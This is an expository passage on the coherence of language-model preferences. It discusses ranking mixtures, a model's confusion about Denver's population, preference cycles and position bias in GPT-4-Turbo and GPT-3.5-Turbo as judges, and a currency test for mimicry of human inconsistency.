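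A mixture of rankings usually predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, which is better evidence for switching between rankings. In the runaway-car task, the rankings might correspond to different moral outlooks, although Chawla and colleagues have no independent confirmation of this. Different outlooks can't explain different rankings of cities by population, which is a matter of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in its main one, but Denver is actually 19th in the country. Denver was the same city in every prompt, so the model was confused about its population.

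### Cycles in models that act as judges

Developers often have one language model judge the answers of others. Xu and colleagues had two such judges compare pairs of answers that three models gave to the same instruction, and averaged the results over both orders of presentation.

| Judge | Instructions with a cycle | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | Most cycles when the three models were similar in quality |
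| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | Little difference between closely and widely spaced models |

GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to the 25% that coin-flipping would produce, and the order of the answers affected its judgments on more than 96% of instructions. Position bias doesn't explain all the cycles, because GPT-4-Turbo still produced some on instructions where swapping the answers never changed its preference. Asking a judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the improvements from trying six prompt templates as limited.

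Xu and colleagues treated a written answer as the same option regardless of which answer it was compared with. But the other answer can provide information that changes the judgment. If it gives the correct date of a battle, the judge may notice an error it would otherwise have missed, just as the alternative gave buyers information when they compared sound systems on unfamiliar scales. Researchers could check this by showing the judge all three answers before every comparison, and any cycles that remained would need another explanation.

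### Which results survive a finer description

Describing outcomes in more detail is less likely to overturn evidence of coherence than evidence of incoherence. If a model's choices fit a ranking of coarse outcomes, they still fit after we split those outcomes, because we can give every version of an outcome the same utility. The low rate of cycles in large models is therefore still evidence of coherence. The judges' cycles might stop being evidence of incoherence if seeing an answer beside a particular alternative deserves to count as a separate outcome because the comparison reveals a mistake.

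A theorist could also remove order effects by distinguishing "the kayak, listed first" from "the kayak, listed second". By the same rule, a person who always takes the gamble on the left would count as coherent, but hardly anyone would accept that as a preference about gambles. The order effects and the confusion about Denver both remain under any rule that ignores irrelevant differences.

Even cycles that survive would add less to the human case than they appear to. Language models learn from human writing, so an inconsistency they share with people may be copied rather than a second example of a learner that stayed incoherent despite pressure. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a design that can test for copying. Its prompt describes two equivalent currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and states that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chooses between a lottery that pays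 10 units in one currency or the other and a certain amount of the currency people favour. If it accepts fewer than 10 units for certain, it gives up money to get the favoured currency, even though the prompt describes the two as equivalent. Risk aversion could also explain that choice, so the test includes a certain payment of only five units as a check.
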